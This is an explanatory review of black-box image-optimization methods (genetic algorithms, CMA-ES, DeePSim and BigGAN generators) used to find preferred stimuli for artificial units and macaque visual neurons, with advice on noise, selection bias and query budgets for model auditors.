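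They also tested directly whether the generator's biases hide what a network has learned. They trained three networks on 2,000 categories each, of which 1,000 were ordinary and 1,000 were made of altered photographs. For one network they cut the photographs into quarters and shuffled the pieces, for another they rotated the color channels, and for the third they blurred the images. They used the same generator for all three networks. The images it produced for the altered categories looked cut up, wrongly colored or blurred, while those for the ordinary categories often looked normal. This is good evidence that the generator can depict properties that were rare or absent in its own training photographs, at least when gradients guide the search and the target network shares CaffeNet's architecture.

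Objects and scenes are both subjects of ordinary photographs, and none of these tests used medical scans, documents or screenshots. All the targets were convolutional networks, which build up their features from small local filters. In the preprint, Xiao and Kreiman suggest that their generators may suit such targets unusually well because convolutional networks tend to represent images in similar ways. If so, a good result on CaffeNet or ResNet is weaker evidence that the search would work on a model of a different design.

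The search also returns an image for a unit that has learned nothing. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* describes using XDream to obtain preferred images for units in untrained networks. A generator trained on photographs can make such an image look natural, so a natural look alone doesn't show that the unit has learned a concept.

### Where the search starts

All the results so far came from the same 20 random starting codes. When Xiao and Kreiman repeated the search from ten other random sets, the final scores typically varied by less than 10%. The images differed in their pixels but kept similar colors and shapes.

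To see how two such solutions are related, they mixed the codes in steps:

z(α) = (1 − α) z₁ + α z₂

Here z₁ and z₂ are the codes of two evolved images for the same unit, and α runs from 0 to 1. If the images from all the codes in between drove the unit equally well, the differences between the two evolved images would not affect its response. In the late layers fc6 and fc8, the image from the average of the two codes (α = 0.5) drove the unit less strongly than either evolved image, but more strongly than most photographs.

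One explanation is that the unit has separate peaks and responds strongly to two different kinds of image. The other is that the images it responds to strongly form a single connected, curved region. If the region were shaped like a horseshoe, for example, a straight line between the tips would leave it, even though a path inside the region connects them.

Wang and Ponce (2022), in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, looked for such connections in a ResNet50. They evolved an image for a unit, then searched for images that produced a chosen level of response but were as different as possible from the evolved image. Some searches began at the evolved image and others at random codes. If the images at that level formed one connected region, both kinds of search should have ended about equally far from the evolved image. The searches from random codes ended farther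 away in every layer tested, by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.6 in two middle layers and by more in later ones. This suggests separate peaks in the late layers, unless the searches from the evolved image got stuck.

Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, found that the answer changes when the search may alter any pixel. They mixed two photographs that a classifier confidently assigned to the same category and located the mixture with the worst score. Adding a faint pattern to that mixture, at most a few percent as strong as the image, restored the classifier's confidence. The path through the repaired image connected the two photographs with hardly any loss of confidence. Vrabel and colleagues note that finding this pattern resembles making an adversarial example, an image altered almost invisibly so that a classifier gets it wrong.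 Such a path is little evidence that the two photographs share a property a person would recognize. A low-scoring midpoint is thus a reason to investigate two kinds of image separately, but it doesn't prove that the model has two concepts.

Xiao and Kreiman also tried starting the search from photographs. For each unit in four layers of CaffeNet, they took the 20 ImageNet pictures that activated it most, 20 from the middle of the ranking and the 20 that activated it least, and converted them into codes. The choice of pictures made no detectable difference in the second layer, a modest difference in the fourth and the largest difference in the output layer. In the output layer, starting from the best photographs instead of the worst raised the final relative activation by about 0.1 with one conversion method and about 0.7 with the other. Middling and poor photographs did about as well as random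 codes.

The method behind the larger gain ran each photograph through CaffeNet and used the fc6 activations as the code. CaffeNet was also the target, so these codes came from inside the network under test, and an auditor of a hosted model would have no equivalent. But even the smaller gain was statistically reliable, and both gains show that 10,000 queries from a random start often leave an output unit short of its maximum. Close agreement among the scores of ten random starts did not reveal this shortfall, because all ten can stop short by a similar amount.

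As with the monkey neurons, an auditor who runs the search only once can't tell which details of the image to discount. If the unit has separate peaks, that run may have found only one of them, and the unintended concept could belong to another. Repeating the search from several random starts can reveal whether the results fall into distinct groups. At the scale of these experiments, ten runs take 100,000 queries. Unlike a physiologist, the auditor of a labeled classifier usually has good starting photographs. Starting from photographs of goldfish makes a high "goldfish" score easier to reach, but it also steers the search towards the concept the auditor already expects, so the auditor still needs random starts and photographs from unrelated categories.

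Xiao and Kreiman warn that even a varied set of best images doesn't separate the features a unit responds to from those it ignores, or from the effects of context. Like Yamane and colleagues, they see useful evidence in the weaker responses. Each run records thousands of these, so an auditor should save every image with its score.

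## Search algorithms, noise and the number of queries

Xiao and Kreiman's search often fell short of an output unit's maximum even after 10,000 queries, and a session with a monkey allows less than a third as many. How close a search gets with so few queries depends on the rule that uses each round of responses to choose the next codes, and on how well that rule works when responses are noisy. Noise also affects which image ranks highest, because the highest measured response is partly due to chance.

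### Three ways to choose the next codes

The genetic algorithm in the monkey experiments breeds new codes from the most effective old ones, without estimating which direction in the space leads to higher responses. It retests the ten codes that survive each round in case they scored well by chance, which takes a quarter of the queries and slows the exploration.

Finite-difference estimation tries to recover the gradient that a black box withholds. The search moves the current code z a small distance δ in some direction d, then the same distance the opposite way, and compares the two responses:

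slope along d ≈ [r(z + δd) − r(z − δd)] / 2δ

The algorithm measures the slope in several directions, moves the code uphill and repeats. Measuring the slope for each of the code's 4,096 numbers would take 8,192 queries per step, so a practical version can measure only a sample of directions.

Subtraction makes this method sensitive to noise, because it cancels most of the signal but none of the noise. Suppose both images evoke about 20 spikes and their true means differ by one. In the simplest model of neural noise, a Poisson process, the standard deviation of a spike count is the square root of its mean, here about 4.5. The difference between two such counts has a standard deviation of 6.3. An experimenter would need 40 repeats of the pair, or 80 queries, to reduce the standard error of the average difference to one spike, which is still as large as the difference.

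CMA-ES carries a cloud of possible codes from round to round instead of a population. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, describes how each round begins by drawing new codes from this cloud:

z_k = m + σ · N(0, C), for k = 1, …, λ

Here m is the center of the cloud, σ is its overall size and λ is the number of codes per round. N(0, C) is a random draw from a normal distribution whose covariance matrix, C, determines the cloud's shape. The cloud starts out round.

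After collecting the responses, the algorithm moves the center to a weighted average of the better codes, usually the top half. With 40 codes and the usual weights, the top-ranked code contributes about a sixth of the average, so one code that scored high by chance can't pull the center far. Next, the algorithm adds up the recent moves of the center to adjust the step size σ, which grows if the moves point in similar directions and shrinks if they cancel out. Finally, it stretches the cloud along the directions where it found successful codes, which is the "covariance matrix adaptation" in the name.

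CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the responses, so an auditor would get the same search from a model's probability as from its logarithm, unless rounding makes many scores equal.

### Simulated spike noise

Xiao and Kreiman compared their genetic algorithm with finite differences and with natural evolution strategies, a relative of CMA-ES that also samples around a moving center. Without noise, the genetic algorithm performed best in an early and a middle layer of CaffeNet, but both alternatives outperformed it in CaffeNet's late and output layers and in the classification layer of a second network.

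They then added noise by treating each unit's activation as the rate of a Poisson process. They scaled the rate so that a good image, defined as the expected best of 2,500 random photographs, would produce about 20 spikes. With this noise, finite differences did worse than the genetic algorithm in all five layers and often failed to find a good image. Natural evolution strategies did about as well as the genetic algorithm in the two classification layers and worse in the other three. An algorithm chosen by testing on noiseless output units would therefore have been a poor choice for noisy units.

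Noise also hurt the genetic algorithm, whose results for CaffeNet's output units were no longer significantly better than those of random exploration. It tolerated noise better in the other tested layers. When a good image produced only five spikes, two readings of the same images correlated at just 0.08, yet for around half of the units in those layers, the search still found images that activated them more strongly than any ImageNet photograph. The output is the part of a model that an auditor can usually see, but a classifier that returns a numerical score is far less noisy than a neuron firing five spikes.

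### Twelve optimizers with 3,000 queries each

Wang and Ponce tested 12 gradient-free optimizers, each with its default settings and 3,000 queries per run. The targets were units from five layers of AlexNet and five layers of a ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial images. They added simulated noise with a standard deviation of 0%, 20% or 50% of the response. Each run's score was its best activation divided by the highest activation any run reached for the same unit. CMA-ES averaged 0.70 and a simplified version, DiagonalCMA, averaged 0.68. The next best optimizer reached 0.35, and sampling codes at random reached 0.14. Some of the lower-scoring optimizers might have done better with tuning, but the gap is wide.

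In a second round, Wang and Ponce compared three versions of CMA-ES with the genetic algorithm from the monkey experiments, on seven layers of AlexNet. This time they scored each run by the activation its best image would produce without noise. Averaged over layers, standard CMA-ES scored 96% higher than the genetic algorithm with no noise, 52% higher at the 20% level and 46% higher at the 50% level. The results for the output layer matter most to an auditor:

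| Algorithm | No noise | 20% noise | 50% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| CMA-ES | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| DiagonalCMA | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.32 |

At the highest noise level, CMA-ES does about as well as the genetic algorithm with no noise. Reducing the noise can therefore help as much as switching to a better algorithm. The table also slightly overstates how well all three algorithms do, because each run is scored by its truly best image, and an experimenter who sees only noisy readings doesn't know which of the 3,000 images that is.

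For the test in monkeys, Wang and Ponce chose Cholesky-CMA-ES, a version that does less computation between rounds. They ran it and the genetic algorithm on the same neurons, mixing the images from both searches so that a drifting electrode would affect both equally. Of 14 experiments in two animals, they excluded two in which neither search raised the firing rate significantly. In each of the other 12, they divided firing rates by the highest average that any generation of the CMA-ES search had reached. On this scale, the final generation averaged 0.908 for CMA-ES and 0.628 for the genetic algorithm, an advantage of about 44%.

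This is close to the 46% advantage in the simulations with the most noise, which suggests that the simulations were a reasonable guide. However, the comparison somewhat favored CMA-ES. Wang and Ponce had tuned its starting step size for this task, while the genetic algorithm kept its settings from earlier experiments, which often ran much longer. Averaging over the final generation also counts against the genetic algorithm because it keeps making large random changes to its codes. Even so, CMA-ES was the better choice at 3,000 queries, and Wang and Ponce were still using it in the experiments they published in 2026.

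### Why fewer queries than dimensions can be enough

Wang and Ponce found that the shape of CMA-ES's cloud hardly changed during a run, so the algorithm does not cope with having fewer queries than dimensions by learning the best shape. The ratio between the cloud's largest and smallest variance, which is 1 for a perfectly round cloud, was 1.003 at the end of a run for standard CMA-ES and 1.0002 for the Cholesky version.

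The cloud of codes barely changed shape in these runs because the covariance matrix is updated so slowly. For 4,096 numbers, the matrix has more than eight million separate entries. Hansen sets the learning rate roughly in proportion to one over the square of the number of dimensions, because faster learning makes the matrix degenerate. With 40 codes per round, the cloud would need more than a million rounds to lose its original shape, and these runs lasted 75.

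DiagonalCMA learns faster because it adjusts only one variance per number in the code, and its ratio reached 1.12. It did better than standard CMA-ES in AlexNet's earlier layers and worse in the deeper ones. Wang and Ponce suggest that units in early layers depend on only a few directions in the code space, so a crude adjustment is enough.

#### Shrinking angles

An accidental property of this generator's geometry did help. Multiplying a code by a constant mostly changes the image's contrast and leaves its pattern alone, so how different two images look depends mainly on the angle between their codes, not on the straight-line distance.

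As the search proceeds, the center moves away from the origin. Random steps in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so the center's squared distance from the origin grows steadily with the number of rounds. Over a run, the typical angle between two codes in the same round fell from 90 degrees to 29, although the step size σ fell only from 3.0 to about 2.3. At the end, the center is roughly 395 units from the origin and a new code lies about 2.3 × √4,096 ≈ 148 units from the center, which puts two new codes a little under 30 degrees apart. The search thus starts with very different images and ends with small variations on one image.

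Wang and Ponce tested this explanation by building it into a new algorithm, SphereCMA, which keeps every code at the same length, never changes the shape of its cloud, and shrinks the angle on a fixed schedule. Without noise, it beat the other versions in all seven layers, and in the output layer it scored 0.87 against 0.73 for standard CMA-ES. So a search can do without covariance adaptation. Under noise, however, SphereCMA had no general advantage, and at the highest noise level DiagonalCMA did better. Something else in ordinary CMA-ES makes it resistant to noise, but Wang and Ponce did not identify it.

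The shrinking angles also depend on the generator. In BigGAN, which draws realistic objects, a longer code changes the content of the picture, so a search that drifts outward favors whatever long codes depict. The step size needs adjusting too. In the 2026 experiments, Wang and Ponce used steps of 0.06 to 0.4 for BigGAN and 3.0 for the older generator.

#### Directions that change the image

Most of the 4,096 dimensions hardly matter, because moving along them leaves the image looking the same. Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and Its Applications*, measured this with a matrix H:

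d²(G(z), G(z + v)) ≈ vᵀHv

Here v is a small step in the code space, and d is the visual difference between the images before and after the step, as measured by a neural network that approximates human judgments of similarity. H, also known as the generator's metric, is the Hessian of the squared difference (the matrix of its second derivatives). It has 4,096 eigenvectors, which are directions at right angles to one another. Each has an eigenvalue that gives the rate at which the image changes along it.

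For the generator in the monkey experiments, the top 297 directions account for 99% of the sum of H's eigenvalues, and the top 502 for 99.9%. These directions are about the same throughout the code space, so a single averaged H works for the whole search. When Wang and Ponce restricted a search on AlexNet units to 500 directions, the maximum activations were no lower. The 3,000 queries were in effect exploring a few hundred dimensions. Random steps don't reveal this, because each one mixes important and unimportant directions and so changes the image at about the same average rate.

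They also asked 185 people to look for changes in images from four generators, though not the one in the monkey experiments. About 94% saw a change along the top directions and 49% along the bottom ones, even though the steps along the bottom directions were five to ten times as long.

H depends only on the auditor's own generator, so computing it requires no queries to the model. But H ranks directions by what people would notice, and a model may respond to faint patterns that people overlook. A search restricted to the top directions could miss those patterns. The AlexNet result is reassuring for ordinary object categories, but an auditor who suspects a watermark should keep some of the lower-ranked directions.

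In simulations, Wang and Ponce found that searches traveled farther along directions with larger eigenvalues, which change the image more. The correlation was 0.74 among the top 800 directions. In 264 monkey experiments it was 0.32. Searches driven by pure noise from the same starting images gave about 0.2, so much of the effect in monkeys may come from the starting images. The rest would be expected if neurons guide the search only along directions that visibly change the image.

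### Smooth paths from pure noise

Wang and Ponce also analyzed how the center of the cloud moved during each run. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The center traced half a cosine wave along the first direction over the run, a full wave along the second, one and a half along the third, and so on. The first direction accounted for more than 60% of the variance. The monkey experiments produced the same curves as the simulations.

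Such curves looked the same when Wang and Ponce replaced the neuron's responses with random numbers, so they don't show that the responses were steadily guiding the search to the neuron's preferred image.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, had already proved why. Take a random walk of T steps in a space with far more dimensions than steps. When the walk is long, its position along the kth component at time t follows

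cos(πkt/T)

and that component accounts for a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance, or about 61% for the first and 15% for the second. The steps need only average zero and spread over many dimensions. A run of 75 rounds in 4,096 dimensions fits that description well. The analysis picks out the directions in which the walk happened to go farthest, so it makes any walk look purposeful. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, caution neuroscientists more generally that the simple patterns such methods produce can mislead.

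The distance a search travels is no better as evidence. Final codes had an average length of 395 in searches guided by AlexNet units and 391 in searches guided by noise, with a standard deviation of about 7 in each group. The difference is statistically reliable across a thousand runs, but the two groups overlap too much for length to show whether a unit or noise guided a single run.

A drifting search could raise the response somewhat without finding anything specific to the unit. In this generator, longer codes produce higher contrast, and Wang and Ponce note that higher contrast usually excites units more. An experimenter can measure this effect by running a noise-driven search of the same length and showing its final images to the unit. Only the part of the response above that level counts in favor of the evolved image.

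### The best reading is partly luck

Suppose 40 images all have a true mean of 20 spikes, and each is presented once. With Poisson noise, the highest of the 40 readings will be about 30 on average, so an experimenter who reports it will claim a 50% improvement that doesn't exist. With 3,000 such images, the highest reading would be about 38 on average. This is selection bias, which arises because the experimenter reports the same lucky reading that led them to pick the image.

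The same happens with yes-or-no answers. Suppose a model says yes to each of 40 inputs 60% of the time, and an auditor samples ten answers to each. The chance that at least one input gets nine or ten yeses is about 85%, and the highest observed rate among the 40 will average about 91%. The auditor might conclude that the top-scoring input contains something the model strongly associates with yes, even though the model is equally likely to say yes to all 40.

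Testing the winner again corrects this inflation. Ten new presentations of the winning image will average about 20 spikes, give or take 1.4, and ten new answers to the winning input will include six yeses on average. The auditor has to leave out the readings that led to the choice, because pooling the old and new answers would give about 75% yeses, still well above the true 60%.

Noise appears to have inflated the scores in Wang and Ponce's first benchmark. For technical reasons, they recorded the scores of the 12 optimizers with the noise included. Random sampling ignores the responses, so noise can't have led it to better images, but its average score rose from 0.11 without noise to 0.13 at the 20% level and 0.18 at the 50% level. In most layers, CMA-ES also scored higher with the most noise than with none. In the second benchmark, where they recorded noise-free activations, its scores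 fell as noise increased. Wang and Ponce point out that the recorded noise shouldn't change the ranking of the optimizers, which is probably right even though the scores are too high.

In practice, some images really are better than others, so the winner's lead is partly real and partly luck. If the images' true means and the noise are both normally distributed with the same standard deviation, then on average half of the winner's lead over the other images will remain on a retest. If the noise has three times the standard deviation of the true means, only a tenth will remain.

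### Repeats or new candidates

An experimenter can use each query to test a new image or retest an old one. The table shows this trade-off for 40 queries, assuming that the images' true mean responses and the noise both follow bell curves and that the experimenter picks the image with the best average reading. Each entry is the expected difference between the chosen image's true mean and that of an average image, in standard deviations of the true means. The columns differ in the size of the noise relative to the true differences between images.

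| Use of 40 queries | Noise one third as large | Noise equally large | Noise three times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 images, once each | 2.05 | 1.53 | 0.68 |
| 20 images, twice each | 1.82 | 1.52 | 0.80 |
| 10 images, 4 times each | 1.52 | 1.38 | 0.85 |
| 5 images, 8 times each | 1.15 | 1.10 | 0.80 |

When noise is low, showing new images is clearly better than repeating old ones. When the noise is as large as the true differences between images, showing 20 images twice is as good as showing 40 once. Repeating images is better only when the noise is considerably larger, and even then eight repeats are too many.

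The table covers the choice of a single winner. During a search, CMA-ES needs fewer repeats because it averages the better half of each round, which cancels some of the noise. Wang and Ponce showed each image once in their 2026 monkey experiments. If the responses are very noisy, Hansen suggests moving the center only part of the way to the new average, and warns that the rule for adjusting the step size then works poorly. *An Adaptive Re-evaluation Method for Evolution Strategy under Additive Noise* (2024) describes another option, in which the algorithm determines when to measure again.

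The auditor needs repeated readings at the end, to make a claim about a particular image. The image at the center of the final cloud is worth retesting alongside the top scorers, because it reflects readings from many rounds and wasn't chosen for a single lucky one. If the auditor retests ten finalists and picks the best, this brings back a little selection bias, so the final figure should come from another set of readings.

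Confirming a modest effect can take many queries. For a difference between yes rates of 60% and 70% to be twice its standard error, the auditor needs about 180 answers to each input. An auditor with 3,000 queries should set aside several hundred for confirmation before the search begins, because the search will otherwise use them all.

How much of this applies to a hosted model depends on whether it returns a score, a label or a sampled answer. Sampled answers behave like the yes-or-no example. But even a model set to give its most likely answer can respond differently to identical queries, because the provider's computers process many users' requests together. The grouping can change the order in which the computers add numbers, which changes the rounding.

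This kind of variation may be correlated between queries. Ten repeats sent within a second may share the same conditions and agree more closely than repeats sent on different days, so an auditor should spread the repeats over the whole session and alternate them with fixed reference inputs, as in the monkey experiments. If the repeats always agree exactly, more of them add nothing, and the remaining queries are better used on slightly altered versions of the winning image, to test whether its high score depends on its exact pixels.

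## One neuron, two image generators

Almost all the monkey experiments so far used the same generator. Repeating a search with that generator shows which details of an evolved image vary by accident, but it can't show which ones come from the generator's image prior. In 2019, Xiao and Kreiman suggested trying the search with BigGAN, a very different kind of generator. Wang and Ponce did this in monkey experiments published in 2026. They ran one search with each generator on the same neurons in the same session.

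### Textures and objects

DeePSim, the generator from the earlier experiments, mostly makes textures or fragments, whereas BigGAN makes photorealistic pictures of objects. BigGAN's code has 256 numbers, compared with DeePSim's 4,096. Half of BigGAN's numbers set the category. Each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories has its own combination of these numbers, and combinations in between produce pictures partway between categories. The other half set details such as the object's pose and size.

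Wang and Ponce measured how far each generator's images are from ImageNet's photographs, using a standard distance that is zero when two collections have the same statistics. The distance was about 10 for BigGAN, 197 for DeePSim and 400 for random noise. Two other collections of real photographs scored 22 and 44, so by this measure BigGAN's images resemble ImageNet more closely than some real photographs do.

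BigGAN's images are more realistic than DeePSim's, but their range is narrower. Wang and Ponce picked 101 photographs at random and used gradients to find the code that made each generator's image most similar to each photograph. The median pixel correlation between original and reconstruction was 0.89 for DeePSim and 0.60 for BigGAN. BigGAN often matched the overall color but put a single human-like figure in the middle, whatever the photograph showed. A search with BigGAN will therefore tend to end in a picture of an object, even for a neuron that responds to a pattern rather than objects.

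"Texture" and "object" are shorthand for what the two generators tend to make. Wang and Ponce point out that a search can also guide DeePSim to more structured pictures.

### Two searches in one session

The two monkeys had electrodes in V1, V4 and posterior inferotemporal cortex (PIT), the part of inferotemporal cortex nearest to V4. In each session, Wang and Ponce chose one site, usually a multi-unit site, and ran two CMA-ES searches on it, each starting from 30 codes. As in their comparison of search algorithms, the computer mixed the two sets of images so that a drifting electrode would affect both searches. The score was the firing rate between 50 and 200 milliseconds after the image appeared. The settings were the same except for the step size.

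They ran 170 such pairs and kept 154, leaving out unstable sessions and those with fewer than 15 rounds. Fifty-one sites contributed one session each and the rest contributed several, in one case nine, so the 154 sessions come from fewer than 154 sites.

A search counted as successful if the firing rate in two consecutive rounds was significantly higher than in the first two (p < 0.01).

| | V1 | V4 | PIT |
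|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10 | 38 | 106 |
| Successful texture searches (DeePSim) | 10 | 37 | 67 |
| Successful object searches (BigGAN) | 0 | 20 | 65 |

This criterion uses the best pair of rounds in the session, so luck inflates the success rates somewhat. But it inflates them for both searches, so it can't explain why textures did so much better in V1 and V4 and no better in PIT. The pattern was also much the same when Wang and Ponce used the last two rounds instead.

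In all three areas, including V1, BigGAN's first images drew stronger responses than DeePSim's, so the object search's failure in V1 isn't explained by neurons there ignoring pictures of objects. Wang and Ponce take the stronger responses as a sign that BigGAN's default statistics suit visual neurons. Contrast may also contribute, because the searches started from short codes, which make DeePSim's images faint. In V1 and V4, the texture search caught up within a few rounds.

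The searches more likely failed because BigGAN's code offers no convenient way to adjust what a V1 neuron responds to. Such a neuron responds to details in a small patch of the image, such as the orientation of an edge. Changing the numbers in this code changes the category or pose of the whole object, which alters the patch in ways that are hard to predict. In an article by John (2026), *Kempner Researchers Harness Generative AI to Reveal What Neurons “Want”*, Wang compares the neuron and the generator to a patron and an artist who speak different languages. A failed search may therefore mean only that the generator is hard to steer towards the right image.

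In PIT, the two searches often succeeded or failed together, probably because some sites gave a clearer signal than others. With a looser threshold of p < 0.05, both searches succeeded in 61 of the 106 sessions, and only one succeeded in another 25. In those 25 sessions, an experimenter using only the other generator would have recorded a failure.

#### Final responses and speed

To compare the final responses, Wang and Ponce divided each firing rate by the highest average reached in any round of either search in that session. In V4 sessions where both searches succeeded, the final images averaged 0.90 for textures and 0.78 for objects. In PIT, the averages were 0.821 and 0.820. When Wang and Ponce included PIT sessions with only one successful search, objects had a small advantage in one monkey, and neither generator had an advantage in the other monkey.

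They also counted how many rounds a search needed to reach 80% of its gain. The texture search took about 10 rounds in V1, 14 in V4 and 22 in PIT. In PIT sessions where both searches succeeded, the object search was faster, taking 17.7 rounds compared with 22.3 for the texture search. This may be partly because it started with better images.

Wang and Ponce conclude that the match between neurons and BigGAN's objects improves from V1 to PIT. The results support this, but they don't show that PIT neurons respond to whole objects. If whole objects were necessary, the texture search should have ended with weaker responses in PIT, but it didn't.

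### A bird and a brown curve

One PIT site in monkey A shows how much the choice of generator can affect the picture. The texture search began with shapeless patterns and ended with a brown curved surface. The object search began with something like an alpaca and ended with a bird-like creature on grass. In the last two rounds, the site fired about equally to both sets of images, with no significant difference in rate.

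The brown surface evoked an equally strong response without a bird or grass, so neither is necessary for a response that strong. An experimenter who had used only BigGAN might have called this a bird neuron. In John's article, Wang says that calling a neuron a "cat neuron" can be useful but "can also be a trap".

The bird's neck has a curved edge much like the one in the texture image, and Wang and Ponce suggest that this edge drives the site in both pictures. At a site in monkey B, the object search produced a dark, rounded thing with an orange-red center, and the texture search produced a patchwork of colors with a similar orange-red spot in the same place. Again, the two images drove the site about equally well.

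### Looking for the shared feature

People easily find resemblances between two pictures once they know the pictures belong together. Wang and Ponce therefore used several measurements to test whether the two images evolved at the same site are more alike than images evolved at different sites.

Wang and Ponce first estimated which part of the image mattered to the site. A late layer of AlexNet divides an image into a 13-by-13 grid and describes each position with a list of numbers. For each position, they fitted a linear model that predicts the site's firing from those numbers, using the images shown during the search. The better the prediction, the more closely that part of the image was associated with firing. They mapped the quality of the predictions across the grid for the texture search and for the object search, then correlated the two maps.

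They then correlated the fitted models' weights in the most predictive region, which describe what the site responds to there, not where that region is. They also measured how strongly the visual similarity between two images is concentrated in small patches, and compared whole images using a late layer of a ResNet50. Finally, they fitted a model of the site to each search, used it to synthesize a new image that emphasizes the important features, and compared the resulting images.

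| Measurement | Same site | Different sites |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the maps (median) | 0.13 | 0.004 |
| Correlation of the model weights (median) | 0.034 | 0.003 |
| Concentration of similarity in small patches (mean) | 0.0017 | 0.0016 |
| Similarity of the evolved images (mean) | 0.414 | 0.397 |
| Similarity of the re-synthesized images (mean) | 0.539 | 0.521 |

All five differences are statistically significant and in the same direction, but they are small. The map correlations ranged from −0.18 to 0.60 for individual sites and from −0.43 to 0.52 for different sites, so the two groups overlap heavily.

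The correlation between the maps is the clearest result, but it shows only that the same part of the image mattered in both searches. Two maps from one site could overlap because the site's receptive field stays in the same place, even if the site responded to a curved edge in one image and something unrelated in the other.

The model weights are more relevant because they concern the feature itself, but their correlation was only 0.034. The effect size Wang and Ponce report means that a randomly chosen same-site pair has a higher correlation than a randomly chosen different-site pair about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

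For the similarity of the evolved images, the corresponding figure is about 56%, assuming the values are normally distributed. Even this figure may overstate how specific the images are to their site. Wang and Ponce compared each texture image with the object images from all 153 other sessions. Given the number of sessions in each area, about 46% of these comparisons paired sites in different areas, such as V4 and PIT. If images from the same area tend to look alike, these cross-area pairs would produce some of the gap even if the images had no features particular to one site. Comparing only sites within the same area would remove this problem.

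The re-synthesized images don't strengthen the case much. They were more similar to each other than the evolved images were, by 0.125 for same-site pairs and 0.124 for different-site pairs, so the procedure made images more alike whether or not they came from the same site.

But a small difference in whole-image similarity doesn't rule out an important shared feature. If two images share only an orange-red spot, the rest of their content will keep the similarity low. Noise in the responses also keeps each search from quite reaching the best image. Wang and Ponce ran the same comparison on artificial units, which have no noise. Images evolved for the same unit were most alike when they came from the same generator and less alike when they came from different generators. Images for different units were the least alike. So changing the generator reduces the similarity even when the unit and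 its responses are perfectly stable.

The maps also have the weakness of depending on AlexNet's features. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), on which Wang also worked, reports that leading models seemed to predict neural responses equally well until researchers used them to synthesize images meant to control a neuron's firing precisely. A map from one network that predicts well could therefore point to the wrong feature. However, Wang and Ponce repeated the comparison of the re-synthesized images with three networks and found the same small advantage for same-site pairs in each.

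### Equal spike counts at different times

The search adds up all spikes between 50 and 200 milliseconds after the image appears, so two images can get the same score even if their spikes come at different times. This happened in PIT, where the evolved textures drew stronger responses from 50 to 90 milliseconds and the evolved objects drew stronger ones from about 110 milliseconds on. In V4, textures drew stronger responses until 110 milliseconds, and the two were about equal after that.

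Contrast might explain part of the delay, because neurons generally respond sooner to high-contrast images and the two generators' images differ in contrast. But the neurons may also change what they respond to, as Shi and colleagues found for face-selective neurons. Caltech's *Fixed or Flexible?* puts that switch at roughly 20 milliseconds. The neurons also respond to inanimate objects before the switch, according to The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate*.

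A PIT site could therefore respond to a local pattern early and to something more like an object later. In that case, DeePSim's images would gain most of their score in the early period and BigGAN's in the late one. Consistent with this, the two images from a session tended to be less alike when the site's responses to them differed more in time course. The correlation was −0.29 across 87 sessions, so differences in timing account for only about 9% of the variation in similarity. The difference in average firing rate did not predict similarity.

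Running a separate search for each time window would test this idea. If searches with the same generator produced different images for the site's early and late responses, the image evolved for the total spike count would be a compromise between them.

### One local feature or several unrelated ones

Wang and Ponce consider two explanations for why one site can lead to such different images. The site may respond to one local feature that both images contain, such as the curved edge. Or it may respond to several unrelated things, with each search ending at whichever one its generator makes most easily.

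Interpretability researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated properties of the input, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) defines the term. One proposed cause is superposition, the subject of *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). On this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several units, so each unit helps represent several features. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that polysemantic units also appear in networks with spare capacity. Finding a polysemantic unit therefore doesn't establish superposition.

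There is some evidence for mixed responses in the monkey brain. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) analyzed the responses of 449 sites in macaque inferotemporal cortex to 1,379 pictures of faces and objects. They used a clustering algorithm to find patterns of activity across many sites. The pictures that best matched each pattern had more in common than the pictures that most excited a single site, and some patterns corresponded to faces, keyboard keys or round objects. Klindt and colleagues suggest that the brain may use superposition. However, they found a similar advantage for clusters in untrained artificial networks, so part of the advantage must come from something other than learned features.

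Wang and Ponce favor the shared local feature. They cite *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches*, in which Waidmann, Koyano and colleagues used recombined photorealistic images to test whether neurons that seem to encode a face's identity respond to its local features or its overall structure. That study concluded that local features drive the responses. If even neurons associated with a face's identity depend on its parts, a PIT site could plausibly respond to the edge of a neck rather than to a bird.

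The measurements from the paired searches support this explanation less firmly. If every site responded to unrelated things in the two images, same-site pairs should be no more alike than different-site pairs, apart from effects of position or cortical area. Same-site pairs were slightly more alike, which is evidence against that extreme case. But the average similarity could also be slightly above chance if only some sites respond to a shared feature.

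Images evolved for one artificial unit with the two generators are also more alike than images evolved for different units. But *Toy Models of Superposition* notes that researchers have found many polysemantic units in artificial networks. A population that includes such units can therefore pass this test, so passing it doesn't show whether a particular site responds to one feature or several.

Most of the sites were also multi-unit, so a site may respond to two unrelated features even if each of its neurons responds to only one. Wang and Ponce allow that superposition may occur in certain time windows.

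A more direct test for any one site would be to edit the images. An experimenter could show the orange-red spot alone on a gray background, then show both images with only the spot replaced. If the spot is the shared feature, it should evoke a strong response by itself, and both images should lose most of their effect without it. If one image still evokes a strong response without the spot, something else in that image also drives the site. The maps can help the experimenter decide where to cut, but they can't identify the shared feature on their own.

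A local feature is a reasonable first hypothesis and is easy to test, but whether it explains PIT in general remains open.

### Artificial units reached higher scores with textures

Wang and Ponce also ran paired searches on units in image classifiers. DeePSim reached higher activations than BigGAN in every layer they tested, including the last one, which outputs the category scores. The result did not depend on the search algorithm. In 97,730 runs that used gradients on two versions of ResNet50, the median activation was 5.22 for DeePSim and 1.115 for BigGAN.

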